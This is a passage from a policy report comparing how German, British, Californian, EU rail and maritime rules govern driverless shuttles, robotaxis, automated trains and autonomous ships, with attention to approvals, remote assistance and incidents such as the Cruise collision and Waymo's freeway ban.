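| Approval of the operating area | Authority chosen by the German state | The shuttle can safely use these particular streets |
| Registration | Local vehicle registration authority | This individual shuttle may have number plates |
| Passenger transport licence | Licensing authority under state law | The bus company may carry paying passengers |
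| Appointment of technical supervisors | Bus company | Qualified people are on duty when the shuttle runs |

The third decision may overlap with the second. The wording of the Road Traffic Act makes no exception for vehicles that already have EU approval, but EU law generally prevents Member States from rejecting approved vehicles over features the approval covers. The KBA should therefore focus on what German law adds, such as whether the shuttle proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and refuses dangerous instructions.

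The state authority could still refuse the route, for example because it includes a left turn across a tram line where a wall blocks the view. The French authority approved the shuttle for a type of environment and probably never examined that junction. Its approval would remain valid throughout the EU, and the bus company could apply again with a route that avoids the turn.

After the service starts, the supervisor decides whether to allow each manoeuvre the shuttle proposes. The KBA and the state authority can each demand data from the bus company, including when the supervisor intervened and how good the radio connection was. Either authority can withdraw its own approval. An objection or court case does not suspend the withdrawal, so the shuttle must stay off the road during the dispute.

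The EU regulation leaves room for all these national decisions. The European Commission states in the recitals that Member States keep the right to regulate driverless vehicles in traffic and in local transport services. The approval certificate lists the countries and areas for which the manufacturer has declared that the system follows local traffic rules. *Implementation of EU 2022/1426*, a report on how the rules work in practice, advises Member States to amend their own laws to accommodate these vehicles.

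For an ordinary car, type approval covers the vehicle, and a driving licence shows that a person can use it on unfamiliar roads. This is why other countries could so easily accept one authority's approval of Tesla's supervised system. A driverless shuttle has no licensed driver, so another authority has to check that the vehicle can cope with the roads in question and that a competent company is running it.

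An operator in Germany needs approval from several authorities, and a company expanding into another German state must apply for a new operating area. But according to the Bundestag's research service, studies and industry groups see the lack of internationally harmonised rules and standards as the greatest obstacle to a wider market. Bitkom, an industry association, wants to change passenger transport law, which still imposes duties designed for drivers and requires hire cars with drivers to return to base between bookings.

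### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whose main scheme covers Great Britain, first addresses who is legally responsible for the driving. A vehicle passes the act's self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Tesla's supervised system could not pass in its present form because its driver must be ready to intervene. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

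Each authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or the developer of its software. This company must be of good repute, have sufficient funds and be able to keep the vehicle passing the self-driving test. If the vehicle starts running red lights after an update, the government can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime, and senior managers can be personally liable.

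The other roles depend on whether the vehicle needs a person who can take over:

- A **user-in-charge** sits where they could drive but does not have to watch the road while the system is on. If the vehicle crosses a red light, the user-in-charge is not guilty of the driving offence. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must be fit to take over.
- A **licensed operator** is responsible for journeys with no user-in-charge, such as those of a driverless taxi. It has to detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The same company may be both the operator and the authorised self-driving entity.

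To hand control to a user-in-charge, the system issues a transition demand and must allow enough time for a response. When that time ends, the user is responsible for the driving again, even if they have not reacted, but the vehicle must still be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. The wide spread of response times in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study suggests that the time allowed will be hard to set. A longer period protects people who are slow to respond, but the system must then predict well in advance when it will reach its limits.

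The British act regulates the person in the control room in much less detail than German law does. It leaves the requirements for licensed operators to later regulations, which could set staffing levels or qualifications but do not have to copy the German engineering requirement. British law identifies more clearly who is responsible for the driving itself. In Germany, the technical supervisor is responsible for their own mistakes and the vehicle's keeper for maintenance and damages, but neither takes over all of the driver's responsibility for traffic offences. In Great Britain, the authorised self-driving entity faces sanctions if its vehicle drives badly, even if no individual made a mistake.

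Compensation works in much the same way in both countries. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured when a vehicle was driving itself. They do not have to identify a software fault before they are paid, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents, much as accident investigators do in aviation and rail.

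British law also separates approval of the vehicle from permission to run a service. A company can apply for an automated passenger service permit, which replaces the ordinary taxi, private hire or bus rules that assume a driver. For a taxi-like service, the company needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The authority can refuse a service in its area, much as a German state can refuse a route.

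The act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of its scheme depends on further regulations. The government aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward the passenger permits so that companies could start small pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. These pilots can show how operators respond to problems before the government settles the final requirements, if companies are required to report those problems in enough detail.

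## Driverless taxis in California

Regular driverless services are already routine in some American cities, while Germany and the United Kingdom are still preparing for them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo, a sister company of Google, provides more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Many of its passengers are in California, where the authorities have twice had to decide what to do when a driverless taxi service endangers people.

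### Who decides what

| Body | What it decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (federal) | Vehicle safety standards, defect investigations and recalls | Does not approve vehicles before sale |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permits for testing and deployment, including where and when the cars may drive | Does not set vehicle design standards |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Whether a company may carry passengers and charge them | Depends on the DMV's permit for the driving itself |
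| Cities | Management of streets, police and fire services | Can object to a service but cannot refuse it |

A driverless taxi company needs permission from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission. When the DMV enlarged Waymo's operating area in November 2025, Waymo still needed the commission's approval to serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV revised its rules in 2026, but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the commission's requirements stayed the same.

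San Francisco can object to driverless taxi services but, unlike a German state or Transport for London, cannot refuse consent. Its objections have had little success. In January 2023 its transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's plan for citywide commercial service. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic, some for minutes and others for hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That August the commission allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for rides at any hour.

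### The DMV's 2026 rules

Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. Under the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can impose such a cut, exclude a company from certain areas, road types or weather conditions, shorten its operating hours, or require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

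The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines two remote roles. A **remote assistant** gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, or alerts it that it needs to stop safely. A **remote driver** steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it aligned both definitions with SAE's after companies objected to the first draft. In its safety case, a company must describe when a vehicle calls for help, how fast remote staff respond, what they can see and how they are trained. It must also state the average and maximum delay on the connection. The DMV's *Second Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.8*, the last draft before adoption, extended the qualification and training rules for remote staff who work with test vehicles to those who work with vehicles in commercial service.

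Companies must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Officials can order a fleet out of an emergency area, with a time limit of two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Under the state law behind these provisions, a remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, and an official at the scene may move it or direct it to move. This gives some human oversight to people who work for neither the manufacturer nor the operator, which is sensible because a firefighter can see a hose that a car is about to drive over, while a remote assistant may not. The emergency provisions apply from 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

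A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice's main effect is to start a DMV review, though newspapers often call it a ticket. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer believed the car could have injured someone. The DMV can then ask for video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

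The DMV also changed what companies report. Those testing cars used to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the automated driving was switched off. The DMV dropped this requirement because many disengagements were routine precautions and revealed little about safety. Companies now report total mileage, failures that prevent the system from driving reliably, and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. Reports on stuck cars must include how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks.

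Companies must report a stuck car under this heading only if someone has to collect it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. They need not report a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes if a remote assistant gets it moving without driving it. The DMV will therefore learn more about when remote assistance failed than about how often cars depend on it.

### What a remote assistant does

When a Waymo car's software cannot resolve a situation, such as whether a lane is closed, the car can send camera images and a question to a remote assistant. The assistant might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a path around the obstacle. The software still drives the car and can reject the suggestion. The assistant does not watch each journey and is not responsible for emergency braking.

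In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though not all the cars would have been driving at once. The assistants worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo put the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. If images take 250 milliseconds to arrive and the reply takes as long, a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 15 metres before the reply reaches it, even if the assistant responds instantly. This delay is tolerable for advice to a stationary car but would make remote steering at speed dangerous.

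In 2023 Cruise reported that it had one human assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that the cars received help for 2% to 4% of the time they were driving. A low ratio of staff to cars may mean that the cars rarely need help, or that they sometimes have to wait for it.

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm this first. Waymo said that so many cars asked at once that some answers came late, which added to the congestion. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs.

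Remote assistants can also give quick answers that are wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the assistant answered incorrectly and the car drove past the bus. The software's query was appropriate, so the failure was in the human's answer. Clearer images or a second opinion might have prevented the mistake, but the technical qualification that Germany requires of its technical supervisors probably would not have.

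### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began its usual response of pulling over. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

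Most driverless systems rely on a safe stop when something goes wrong, and in this case the safe stop caused part of the harm. A remote assistant would have had only seconds to realise that someone was under the car and keep it from moving.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV maintains that they showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, however, concluded that the staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm confirmed that the staff had not pointed out the dragging, although about 100 employees already knew of it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

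On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise halted driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned. Its penalties in 2024 were $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal investigators. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after investing more than $10 billion in Cruise. Losing the permits and the trust of the authorities that issued them did far more damage than the fines.

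The DMV faced the same difficulty as the FAA did with MCAS, because it depended on the company it was supervising for the facts it needed. The 2026 rules help by requiring crash reports under every type of permit and by letting the DMV demand specific information about an incident. But officials still have to know what to ask for, and in 2023 the DMV did not know to ask about the dragging.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

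Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. By spring 2026, some of its cars were driving past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and recalled 3,871 of them in June, a figure that eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes to Business Insider. Waymo gradually resumed freeway trips in late July.

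The problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic when a Waymo tried to get around them and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

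On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Under the DMV's rules, a hazard is imminent if severe injury is substantially likely should operations continue until an investigation is complete, so the DMV can act before anyone is hurt. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricts both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit.

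The order shows the value of graduated sanctions. Before 2026, the DMV would have had to choose between suspending Waymo's whole service and asking it to cooperate. Now it could bar Waymo from one type of road and leave city streets open. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The changes that followed the May incidents failed, so the DMV has good reason to ask for more than a software update and assurances.

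Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Later in November it filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for this by 30 November, so it is keeping driverless trips off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed this problem with new software before it filed the recall.

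Remote assistance has the same weakness here as EASA's remote oversight and Germany's technical supervision, since software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request help. Waymo could reduce the problem by having separate software compare each car's route with official road-closure data and alert a remote assistant when they conflict.

### What Waymo's crash figures show

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes. This implies that Waymo expected human drivers to have about 1,025 injury crashes over the same distance, compared with about 185 for its own cars.

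In their published method, Waymo's researchers compare the crashes the company must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes and estimates of distance driven for human drivers in the same areas. They adjust for where in each city Waymo drives most, and for injury crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at about a third of all injury crashes. This last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be roughly 75%.

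The comparison is much fairer than Tesla's because it matches the places where the cars drive, and there is no driver on board to prevent the software's mistakes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical because crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

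Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, and that many of its miles therefore come from versions that no longer exist. He also thinks driverless cars will have to be far safer than human drivers as they spread.

The figures and the freeway ban are compatible. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds safe miles to Waymo's record, even if it misses a worker by a metre. The total also includes a lot of city driving, so a serious problem on freeways could have little effect on it. A flaw shared by all 4,488 cars can cause many similar incidents before it shows up in crash statistics.

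The figures are even weaker evidence on human oversight. Like Tesla's, they measure the machine and the people overseeing it together, so they do not show how often assistants helped or were wrong. To judge that, the DMV would need the number of requests for help, the waiting times and a sample of the answers.

### Federal rules

No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on performance requirements, which would have to be objective and testable. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July, gives no date for proposing them.

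The agency has moved faster to remove obstacles. Between March and June 2026 it proposed changes to five standards so that cars without manual controls would no longer need equipment meant for a human driver, such as a gear display or windscreen wipers. None of the proposals deals with remote staff.

Manufacturers can apply to NHTSA for exemptions from standards their vehicles do not meet. NHTSA used to attach fixed conditions to these exemptions, or none at all. It now plans to set operating conditions that it can tighten or relax as the technology changes, an approach similar to the DMV's permits. These conditions usually won't apply to cars that keep their steering wheel and pedals, because such cars can usually meet the standards without an exemption.

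In June the United States also voted for the UN's global technical regulation on driverless systems. The vote requires NHTSA to begin considering whether to adopt the regulation into American law, but not to adopt it.

For now, NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. From mid-June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its contacts with companies about reported crashes had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Companies must report crashes under an enforcement order, which NHTSA plans to replace with a permanent regulation. The order covers only crashes, so it does not require a company to report a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing.

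## Automated trains

Driverless trains are decades older than driverless taxis, but almost all of them run on tracks that nobody else can enter. Walls, fences and platform doors keep people away from a driverless metro, so the train does not need to detect obstacles. On an ordinary railway, cars cross the line, trees fall on it and animals wander along it. Fencing all of it would cost too much, according to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023), so developers use AI to detect obstacles when there is no driver to see them.

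### Four grades of automation

Rail engineers grade train automation on a scale from IEC 62267, an international standard for urban rail. Guidance on unattended trains from the British regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (*Goal-setting Principles*), also includes a grade 0 for driving by sight. The table combines descriptions from the EU Agency for Railways (ERA, 2022) and *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026).

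| Grade of automation | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Enforces speed limits in the background | The driver accelerates, brakes and watches the track |
| GoA2 | Also adjusts the speed | The driver stays in the cab and watches the track and the instruments |
| GoA3 | Drives the train | An attendant on board checks the doors, helps passengers and deals with emergencies |
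| GoA4 | Does everything, including during disruptions | Nobody works on board |

The Grade of Automation (GoA) scale measures how many tasks staff have handed over to automation, and a train's grade doesn't show whether it uses AI. A GoA4 metro can run on conventional software, while a GoA1 train may carry an AI camera that warns its driver. The grade also doesn't show where the driver sits. Europe's Rail, the EU's partnership with industry for rail research, classes remote driving as GoA1 because a person still does the driving.

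Human oversight changes most between GoA2 and GoA3. A GoA2 driver seldom uses the controls but is still the only one watching the track ahead. At GoA3 the attendant may be in the last carriage, so software has to detect obstacles such as fallen trees. Only a few railway projects have reached even GoA2 with the European system for main lines.

### A Czech railcar in open country

The signalling company AŽD Praha has automated EDITA, a rebuilt railcar that runs on a 24-kilometre rural line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. The line has several level crossings without barriers or lights. Two cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scan the track, and the software decides whether to slow down, sound the horn or stop, according to Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways*.

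The automation works within limits set by the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends signal information to the cab and brakes a train that goes too fast or too far. ETCS would prevent EDITA's software from accelerating the train past a stop signal. But Gurnik and colleagues point out that ETCS was not designed to handle obstacles. If the sensors miss a car on a crossing, only a person can catch the mistake.

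A driver in the cab supervises AŽD's automated trains. AŽD keeps one on board because Czech law has no rules yet for running such trains without a driver, according to its *Technological revolution on the railway* (2025). Expats.cz reports that ETCS stopped the train on one run after the driver failed to press the vigilance button, which is meant to confirm that the driver is alert. A driver can press the button regularly without looking at the track, so pressing it does not prove alertness.

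Between April and early October 2025, EDITA covered more than 3,000 kilometres with passengers, at up to 60 km/h. AŽD recorded no malfunctions in the software or controls. It reports that the train stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car whose driver had ignored the stop signal at a crossing.

These results are encouraging but come from only 3,000 kilometres. Even if nothing went wrong over that distance, the true failure rate could be as high as one per 1,000 kilometres, at the usual 95% confidence level. AŽD also gives no figures for detection distances, false alarms or driver interventions. Stopping for a hare suggests the system is cautious, which is tolerable on a quiet branch line, but frequent unnecessary stops on a busy main line would delay other trains and could injure standing passengers.

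In the next stage, AŽD plans to move the driver to a control room with an emergency stop button, where the driver can also control the train's speed and braking when needed. Tests planned for early 2026 covered more than 20 situations, each with a defined correct response. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2025) includes tests of logging in to the remote controls, transferring control and routine driving. The partners also wanted to find out whether one supplier's parts could replace another's. Visitors saw live demonstrations on the line in June 2026. AŽD aims to run autonomous trains every day on a second line, between Čížkovice and Obrnice, by 2030.

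### ERA and the national safety authorities

Even if Czech law allowed trains without drivers, the vehicle would still need an authorisation before it went on the market, and the company running it would need a safety certificate. ERA issues both when the trains will operate in more than one Member State. For trains that stay in one country, the applicant can choose between ERA and the national safety authority. Aircraft manufacturers have no such choice, because EASA certifies their designs itself.

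The European Parliament describes vehicle authorisation as a dual system that depends on where the vehicle will run. AŽD could therefore apply to the Czech rail authority, Drážní úřad, to authorise a train for its own rural lines. If it wanted to sell the same train for services into Germany, it would have to apply to ERA, which would involve both countries' authorities in the assessment.

National safety authorities always authorise the fixed equipment, including track, power supply and trackside signalling. They also inspect railways in daily use. The separation between trackside and onboard authorisation matters for EDITA because AŽD has been testing a camera at level crossings that detects whether the crossing is clear and sends the result to the train. The camera is beside the track and the brakes are on the train, so two separate authorisations may depend on the same AI output.

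The European Commission began a review of ERA's mandate in December 2025. In *Revision of the ERA Regulation* (2026), the European rail operators' association CER asks for a focus on cost efficiency and the agency's core tasks. Work on AI would compete with those tasks for staff, but driverless trains would also make one of them, vehicle authorisation, harder.

### The common safety method

Using software instead of a driver to watch the line ahead is a change to the railway system, so the company proposing it must follow Regulation (EU) No 402/2013. Drážní úřad's *CSM (Common Safety Method)* explains that the regulation's common safety method applies to train companies, track operators, maintenance companies and applicants for authorisations.

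1. The company decides whether the change is significant for safety. It considers the worst credible consequence of a failure, how new and complex the technology is, and how easily it could monitor or undo the change.
2. If the change is significant, the company defines the system and identifies what could go wrong.
3. It shows that each risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly.
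4. An independent assessment body checks whether the company applied the method correctly and whether the results support its conclusions.

ERA notes that the regulation also sets criteria for the assessment body's competence. The body reports its findings, but the company remains responsible for safety and the authority decides on the authorisation. A body with long experience of signalling may know little about training data, and its independence would then be of limited use.

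The simplest option for AI that looks for obstacles might be to compare it with a human driver. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that the driver can count as the "reference system". A reference system must have an acceptable safety record, similar functions and interfaces, and similar conditions of use. Tagiew and Balaji work at a research centre attached to Germany's rail authority, but the paper is not an official position.

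Tagiew and Balaji consider an ordinary colour camera similar enough to the human eye for this comparison. Other sensors may not be, in which case the applicant has to prove at least the same level of safety in another way. The rule therefore makes approval easier for systems whose sensors resemble the human eye, even though lidar's main attraction is that it works in the dark.

### How well drivers see obstacles

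Human drivers set a low standard for automated trains to meet. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an unnamed European region between January 2022 and January 2024, which found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%) and only about 12% across all conditions.

Most of this has to do with braking distance. In German field experiments, drivers typically noticed a person on the track from 240 metres away, or from 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night the distance was less than 60 metres, with or without the jacket. The table assumes steady braking at 0.7 m/s² and leaves out reaction time:

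| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Could a driver who sees a person at 240 metres stop in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 90 metres | Yes |
| 60 km/h | 200 metres | Yes, with a quick reaction |
| 100 km/h | 550 metres | No |
| 160 km/h | 1,410 metres | No |

At 160 km/h, a train with a system that detected people from twice as far away would still hit most of them, though it could sound the horn sooner and reduce the speed of impact. Better sensors would help most on slow lines and at night. At 40 km/h in the dark, the driver in this example would see the person too late to stop, but a system with a range of 100 metres could just about stop the train in time.

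Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 reaction measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, which appeared about 800 metres ahead. Speeds ranged from 40 to 160 km/h. The data can serve as a target for reaction time, but the drivers knew cubes would appear and saw several in half an hour. A driver who has met no obstacle for a year would probably react more slowly. The cleaned data also omit how many cubes the drivers missed, which matters more than how slowly they reacted.

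People also make mistakes when reading signals. Drážní úřad (2026) counted 177 signals passed without permission in Czechia in 2025, about the same as in 2022, and lists inattention among the risks. These figures are a weaker argument for AI, because ETCS can prevent many such errors without it. AI that reads signals is most useful on lines without ETCS.

An approval based on matching the average driver would not settle who does the driver's other work. After a collision, a driver can call for help, warn other trains and lead passengers away from a fire. The common safety method allows a company to compare one function at a time, so the company would need separate evidence that someone else can do this work on a GoA4 train with no staff on board.

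### Article 106 and the technical specifications

Article 106 of the AI Act adds a paragraph to Article 5 of the rail interoperability directive. As in other sectors, the new paragraph, reproduced in DATUREX's *Amendment to Directive (EU) 2016/797*, requires the Commission to take Article 14 and the Act's other high-risk requirements into account when it adopts measures on AI safety components.

These measures are the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), which set detailed requirements for each part of the rail system. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016), the Commission sets the objectives of a TSI in a delegated act, asks ERA to draft the text, and then adopts the TSI in an implementing act. Article 106 covers both kinds of act.

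A TSI can also specify the professional qualifications of staff who operate or maintain equipment. The Commission could therefore use one to link a system's design to the competence of the person overseeing it, for example by requiring that a remote operator know when the obstacle detection is unreliable. It could do this even though Article 106 does not amend the separate EU directive on train drivers' licences.

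The EU's current technical specification for interoperability (TSI) on signalling and train control dates from 2023, before the AI Act. It specifies automatic driving only up to grade of automation 2 (GoA2), where a driver watches the track, and contains no requirements for AI that watches the track in place of the driver or for human oversight of such AI. The only specifications for GoA3 and GoA4 come from R2DATO, a €160.8 million research project under Europe's Rail. Gurnik and colleagues found gaps in how these specifications cover perception and locating the train, and had to use interim solutions for the Czech tests.

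Europe's Rail expects some of R2DATO's results to feed into future TSIs. If a TSI cannot yet cover a technical point, the directive requires the TSI to list it as open, and national rules can cover it instead. An AI train might therefore face different human oversight requirements on each side of a border for a while, an obstacle of the kind TSIs are meant to remove.

### Metros and trams

The interoperability directive does not apply to metros, trams, light rail vehicles or separate local networks. Article 106 therefore does not affect them, and AI in a metro train does not count under Annex I as part of a product covered by the directive. Annex III does not list rail either. Unless another law in Annex I covers the equipment, the AI Act leaves the safety of such systems to national law.

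A camera system that stops the vehicle when a passenger falls in front of it could face three different regimes:

| Where it is used | Main law | Does Article 14 of the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cable car | AI Act and the EU cableway regulation | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Main-line train | Rail interoperability directive | Only through a future TSI |
| Metro or tram | National law | No |

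The EU has no common rule on who must be able to override a tram that uses AI to look for pedestrians, though national law may protect passengers well enough. In Germany, for example, a federal regulation called BOStrab covers trams and metros, and the states appoint the authorities that supervise them. Metro authorities have supervised driverless trains for decades, but mainly trains that use conventional automation on closed tracks. A tram that relies on AI to detect pedestrians in a shopping street poses a much harder problem.

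Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, already supervises AI in cableways under the AI Act. It says in *Artificial Intelligence* that it is preparing for a possible wider role in rail.

### Remote driving and depot runs

Most other European trials start with short, slow movements in depots and sidings. In the German project AutomatedTrain, a Siemens train started up, checked its own systems and drove itself between a siding and a platform at up to 40 km/h. If it detected an obstacle, it could sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre. TÜV Süd was the independent safety assessor for the early stages of development, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026).

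The driverless runs took place at a test centre. On Stuttgart's public suburban network, a second train carried the obstacle detection only in shadow mode, in which the software records what it detects but does not control the train. This works well for comparing the AI with a driver on the same journey without added risk, but it cannot show how passengers or control-room staff would cope when the software brakes. In *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, Siemens presents the project as proof that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible. The tests support that claim for slow movements at a controlled site.

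In September 2025, staff at the headquarters of the Dutch railway NS in Utrecht controlled a train about 120 kilometres away, between Enschede and Hengelo. They coupled and uncoupled trains remotely. In a second demonstration, the train drove itself, obeyed lineside signals and detected buffer stops, vehicles and test dummies. The Italian railway group FS tested remote driving near Bologna in early 2026 for shunting and for when normal operation fails, according to *FS digital automated train trials at San Donato*.

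Unlike an aircraft, an automated train can usually stop and wait until a remote driver is ready. Stopping is less safe in a long tunnel or when there is a fire on board. Remote driving gives little protection against fog or other poor visibility if the driver relies on the same cameras as the software.

R2DATO has drawn up 156 requirements for remote driving, including some on human factors. Published accounts of the demonstrations report that the technology worked, but give no figures for remote drivers' reaction times, errors or workload. Road and aviation research suggests these would depend heavily on whether the driver was already driving or had to take over suddenly.

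### What operators, passengers and unions want

Rail operators see automation partly as an answer to staff shortages. The German operator DB Regio wants it to reduce employees' workload, starting with parking and shunting. Cédric Gallais of the French railway SNCF, which coordinates R2DATO, stresses the need to harmonise operations across Europe, according to Cyprus Mail's *On the right track* (2025). Denmark's state railway has gone furthest on a large network. It has ordered 226 GoA4 trains for Copenhagen's suburban lines and aims for fully driverless operation in 2033, according to Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026).

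In a survey of 519 people in 23 European countries, most preferred GoA2 or GoA3 trains to trains with nobody on board, and their support depended partly on human oversight. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about any one country.

Unions have resisted driverless operation even on closed tracks. RMT and ASLEF oppose it on the London Underground, arguing that passengers need trained staff on the train in an emergency. GoA3 would meet that objection, but it would still remove the driver's job. It would also save an operator much less money than GoA4, because it requires a staff member on every train.

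## Ships without a crew on board

A ship that loses contact with its control room cannot simply stop and wait, as a train can, because it would drift with the wind and current, and help may be a day's sailing away. Shipping law has therefore been written for ships with people on board to keep watch, fight fires and repair the engine. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first global safety code for ships with fewer crew on board or none.

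### A voluntary code until at least 2032

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. These are generally ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. IMO also invites governments to apply the code to smaller cargo ships. It does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft.

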